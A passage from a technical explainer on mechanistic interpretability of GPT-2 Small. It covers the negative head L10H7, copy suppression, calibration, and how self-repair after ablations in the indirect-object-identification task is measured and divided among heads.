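A model might benefit from a head like L10H7 because the head makes it less confident. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head's direct effect changes the spread of the model's probabilities and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most heads concentrate the probabilities and increase overconfidence. L10H7 spreads the probabilities out and reduces overconfidence, more strongly than any other head. The paper also states that removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model underconfident overall. That direction is probably wrong, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident.

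The calibration result shows what the trained head does, which may not be why it formed. McDougall and colleagues propose three theories:

- **Overconfidence.** Once a prediction is nearly certain, more confidence reduces the loss very little if the prediction is right and increases it a lot if it is wrong. Training might therefore favour a head that holds such predictions back.
- **Naive copying.** Early layers learn to copy words from the context, and later heads then learn to correct the excess.
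- **Shared embeddings.** When a model uses one matrix to embed and unembed tokens, its direct path tends to predict the current token again, and a negative head could cancel this.

The third theory doesn't explain negative heads in Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. However, the strongest negative heads the team found were in models that use one matrix for both.

Results from a much smaller model complicate the first theory. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer models with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers in each list were close together, one head learned to copy numbers and the other to suppress them. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and spread the probabilities out, so the head had been making the model more confident. Urdshals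 and Urdshals suggest that copy suppression may raise or lower confidence, depending on what the task requires. However, their two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to the other's output the way L10H7 responds to the output of earlier layers.

The naive-copying theory predicts that copying develops before or alongside suppression during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that copying came first in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three went through a period when they preferred the repeated, wrong name in IOI. At its worst point, the smallest model chose the right name over the wrong one only 31.7% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that were copying the repeated name, and replacing those heads' outputs with averages increased the preference for the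 right name at all three sizes.

The head that would later do most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at that point. In the smallest model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention, but 1,000 training steps later it gave 85%. Dahiya and Blondin then put the fully trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preferences, depending on the model's size.

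These suppressing heads lower the repeated name, which helps the model answer correctly, whereas L10H7 lowers the correct name, so they aren't direct counterparts. Dahiya and Blondin also chose the heads for their effect on IOI and didn't test whether copy suppression is their main role on ordinary text. Copying develops before suppression, which fits the naive-copying theory, but Dahiya and Blondin don't know why it comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct, or the training data may simply cause copying to develop sooner. They propose to distinguish these possibilities by changing how copying develops during training and measuring whether suppression changes with it.

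## How does copy suppression produce self-repair?

When a researcher ablates one part of a network, later parts sometimes change their output in the same forward pass and make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair, and copy suppression is one cause of it. In the IOI task, L10H7 suppresses "John" because the name movers predict it. Ablating the name movers makes that prediction much weaker, so L10H7 attends to "John" less and suppresses it less. The logit of "John" therefore falls by less than the name movers had been adding to it.

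L10H7 doesn't take over the name movers' work. It follows the same rule as before, but there is less for it to suppress.

Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair in the IOI task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Part of the effect resembles copy suppression, because late MLP layers normally lowered the model's top prediction and did so less after an ablation.

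### Dividing up the repair

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair in IOI comes from negative heads. They ablated the name movers and compared each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. A component's share of the repair is its own change divided by the sum of the changes over all later components, $C$:

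$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C} (y_i - x_i)}$$

In an invented example, the name movers add 2.5 to the logit difference and four components come after them:

| Component | Before ($x$) | After ($y$) | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Backup head A | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Backup head B | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | 30% |
| MLP | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −10% |
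| Total | −0.9 | 1.1 | +2.0 | 100% |

The logit difference starts at 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 and ends at 1.1. It falls by 0.5 instead of 2.5 because the later components offset the other 2.0. The negative head contributes 0.8 of that repair, even though it still lowers the correct name's logit after the ablation. This is 40% of the repair and 32% of the original 2.5 loss.

In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the repair. This figure measures how later components change on one task, so it isn't comparable with CSPA's 76.9%, which concerns L10H7's direct effect on ordinary text.

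It is unclear which heads the researchers ablated. They describe ablating all three name movers, but the caption of their plot refers only to the two in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9. The plot also includes the third name mover, L10H0, among the later heads. If they ablated only two, L10H0 counts as one of the components doing the repair, and the 39% would probably change if they ablated it too.

The 39% is copy suppression only if the negative heads changed because the name movers' prediction was gone. To test this, McDougall and colleagues changed only the input to the negative heads, replacing the name movers' output with its value on sentences containing three unrelated names. Each head's attention to the correct name then exceeded its attention to the first mention of the wrong name by an average of only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The heads may still have attended to both names,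 but suppressing both equally would leave the logit difference unchanged. Their preference for suppressing the correct name therefore comes almost entirely from the name movers.

The same pattern may not hold in every model. In a version of GPT-2 Small trained at Stanford, McDougall and colleagues found a head that suppressed the correct name less after they ablated the name movers. But in the intact model, this head attended equally to both names, which L10H7 does not do.

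### How backup heads differ

Much of the remaining repair comes from backup heads, which contribute little in the intact model and start copying the correct name once the name movers are gone. Negative and backup heads both raise the logit difference after the ablation, but they do so in opposite ways:

| Type of head | When name movers copy a name | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
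| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

McDougall and colleagues found this difference in the weights. They took the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary and calculated what a name mover writes when it copies each one. They used that output as the query of a later head and the effective embeddings of the names as its keys:

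$$M = \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)^\top\, W_{OV}^\top\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_{OV}$ belongs to the name mover and $W_{QK}$ to the later head. The diagonal of $M$ measures how strongly copying a name draws the later head's attention to that name. McDougall and colleagues ranked each diagonal entry against the other entries in its column and took the median rank. A median near 1 means the later head attends to names the name mover has copied, and a median near 141 means it avoids them. If copying and attention were unrelated, the median would be about 71.

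The median rank was 1 for L10H7 with either of the layer 9 name movers, and for L11H10 with all three name movers. The backup head L11H2 had the opposite result, with a median of 141 for all three. Two other backup heads, L10H2 and L10H10, had medians between 136 and 139. The name movers' output therefore keeps these backup heads from attending to the correct name, and ablating the name movers removes this inhibition. The pattern is weaker for some backup heads, such as L11H9, which had a median of 39 with one name mover and above 100 with the other two.

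### What the heads respond to

In its simplest form, copy suppression predicts that the negative heads respond to a single direction in the name movers' output, the unembedding vector of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues found that the heads do respond to this direction, but also to other parts of the output.

They first broke down L10H7's attention score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one by which earlier components supplied the query and the key. In the largest terms, the query came from L9H6 or L9H9. They then split the output of these two name movers into a part along the correct name's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more for both.

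Another experiment added scaled copies of L9H9's output to the query input of later heads. Adding only the part along the unembedding vector still increased the negative heads' attention to the correct name, so the predicted token does influence them. It did not consistently reduce the backup heads' attention, which it should have done if those heads responded to the same direction.

A third experiment gave a similar result for the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues intervened on the outputs of the name movers and L10H7, and passed only the resulting changes to the queries of later heads. For most backup heads, removing the part of these outputs along the unembedding vector made little difference to their contribution. Some other information in the name movers' output must control them.

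These results agree with the stricter version of CSPA, in which the unembedding vectors alone explained little of L10H7's attention on ordinary text.

### How L11H10 compensates for L10H7

Copy suppression can also repair the loss of a copy-suppressing head. L10H7 normally reduces the prediction of a repeated word before the residual stream reaches L11H10, which leaves L11H10 less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 removes that reduction, so L11H10 suppresses the prediction more. L10H7 can't compensate for the loss of L11H10 in this way because it is in an earlier layer.

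McDougall and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from L10H7's indirect paths. Removing all of these paths raised the loss by 0.0016, but leaving the connection to L11H10 intact reduced the increase to 0.0008. When the researchers cut that connection, L10H7 still suppressed the word at the output, but L11H10 received an input without L10H7's contribution and suppressed the word again. This double suppression probably causes the extra loss, though it had surprisingly little effect on KL divergence.

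An ordinary ablation of L10H7 tends to understate the head's effect because L11H10 takes over some of the suppression. The same problem makes the name movers look unimportant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set all three name movers' outputs to zero on IOI sentences. The name movers had directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29.

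Gong and colleagues also measured which heads compensated. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10, rose from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the total increase came from outside the known backups. Gong and colleagues don't report the negative heads separately, but the increase outside the known backups is large enough to be consistent with the large share that McDougall and colleagues found.

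Ablating heads one at a time also underestimates their combined effect. Removing the three name movers and the eight backup heads at once lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while the separate effects of the eleven heads add up to only 0.67.

### Repair on ordinary text

Self-repair is less consistent on ordinary text than on IOI sentences, which are unusually uniform. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024), who also worked on copy suppression, ablated individual heads in several model families and found that later components usually restored only part of the lost effect. The amount restored varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

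Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair that don't require attention heads. The first is the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. They estimated that this could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. The second, which they called anti-erasure, involves a small set of MLP neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less once that head is gone. The negative heads in IOI contribute to self-repair in a similar way. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

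### Would a search for backup heads find L10H7?

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, looks for components that become important after a researcher removes a chosen set of heads, $S$. It ablates each remaining head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already gone, and records the change in the logits each time. The score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

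where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the intact model and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change with $S$ removed. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, as its variance under the intact model's probabilities. A head scores highly if ablating it does little at first and much more once $S$ is gone.

With the three name movers as $S$, the score separated the eight known backup heads from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup head would rank above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The strongest standard attribution method that Gong and colleagues applied to the intact model reached 0.665. But ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers, which also requires only the intact model, reached 0.93. Holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so LayerNorm does not create the backup signal.

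The same score would probably miss L10H7. Ablating L10H7 has a large effect while the name movers are active, because the head is suppressing their prediction. Once the name movers are ablated, L10H7 has less to suppress, so the effect of ablating it should shrink and its score should be negative. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that heads whose effects shrink rank lower. They designed the method to find heads that take over a task, so it can miss heads that repair the output by suppressing less.

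Another measure in their paper does identify L10H7. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference increased. A head that goes from strongly negative to weakly negative ranks high on this measure, and L10H7 repeatedly appeared in the top eight. They then held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so these heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 1.62, compared with 0.90 for the top eight from conditional co-ablation. They treat the larger drop as overshooting because their aim was to recover the backup heads. A full account of self-repair should include L10H7, but the two sets also differ in other heads, so L10H7 may not explain the whole difference.

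### Repair as a response already present

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that later components already respond to the signal from earlier components in the intact model, and that ablation reveals this response by reducing the signal. They tested this by changing the signal gradually instead of deleting it.

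For IOI, they used pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two names had swapped places. They then set the output of L9H6 and L9H9 to a dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the heads keep their normal output, and at $\lambda = -1$ they have their output from the other sentence, which promotes the wrong name. At $\lambda = 0$ the output is halfway between the two. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later head $r$ supported the correct name, and fitted a straight line:

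$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the head supports the correct name less when the name movers support it more. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Copy suppression predicts a negative slope for L10H7 because the head suppresses whichever name the name movers promote, and suppressing the wrong name helps the correct one.

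Ten heads from the IOI circuit were in layers 10 and 11, where the change could reach them:

| Head | Role in IOI | Slope | Fits the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
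| L11H10 | Negative | −0.035 | No, curved |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No clear slope |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No clear slope |

L10H7's slope was seven times the next largest. L11H10's results fit a line only after Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7's output, which made L11H10's slope about four times as steep. L10H7 had been absorbing much of the signal before it reached L11H10, as one would expect if both heads suppress the same prediction.

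The weights also support the copy suppression explanation. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how strongly the name movers' output aligns with each later head's query, key and value weights. Only the query alignment predicted the size of the slope, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The name movers therefore seem to affect later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend.

The account fits backup heads less well. L10H7 opposes the correct name in the intact model, so an ablation can reduce that opposition. A backup head may contribute almost nothing in the intact model and still have a negative slope, if $\mathrm{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ cancel at $\lambda = 1$. This counts as opposition only if we treat $\lambda = 0$ as the head's natural state. There is stronger evidence that backup heads respond gradually rather than switching on suddenly. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers'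 output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backup heads' output rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

The dose experiment may also miss some repair. Gong and colleagues found that L10H6's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no clear slope for the same head. Swapping the names changes which name the name movers promote but preserves the part of their output that is shared across the two sentences. Setting the output to zero removes that shared part too. If L10H6 responds to the shared part, it would react to the removal but not to the swap. That would agree with the earlier finding that backup heads respond to something other than the predicted name.

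Ahmad and colleagues also tested True/False judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose components whose weights promote or suppress truth-related words, so these proportions may not hold for others. In these models, LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's upper figure.

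The straight line is only an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues tested it on held-out doses that lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves could have passed the test too. In the larger models, a curve predicted the held-out doses better than the line did. The responses level off beyond $\lambda = -1$, and ordinary ablations can fall outside the range where the line holds. On IOI, replacing L9H6's output with its average did so for 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. The same ablation method can therefore disturb two heads by very different amounts, even before any later head compensates.
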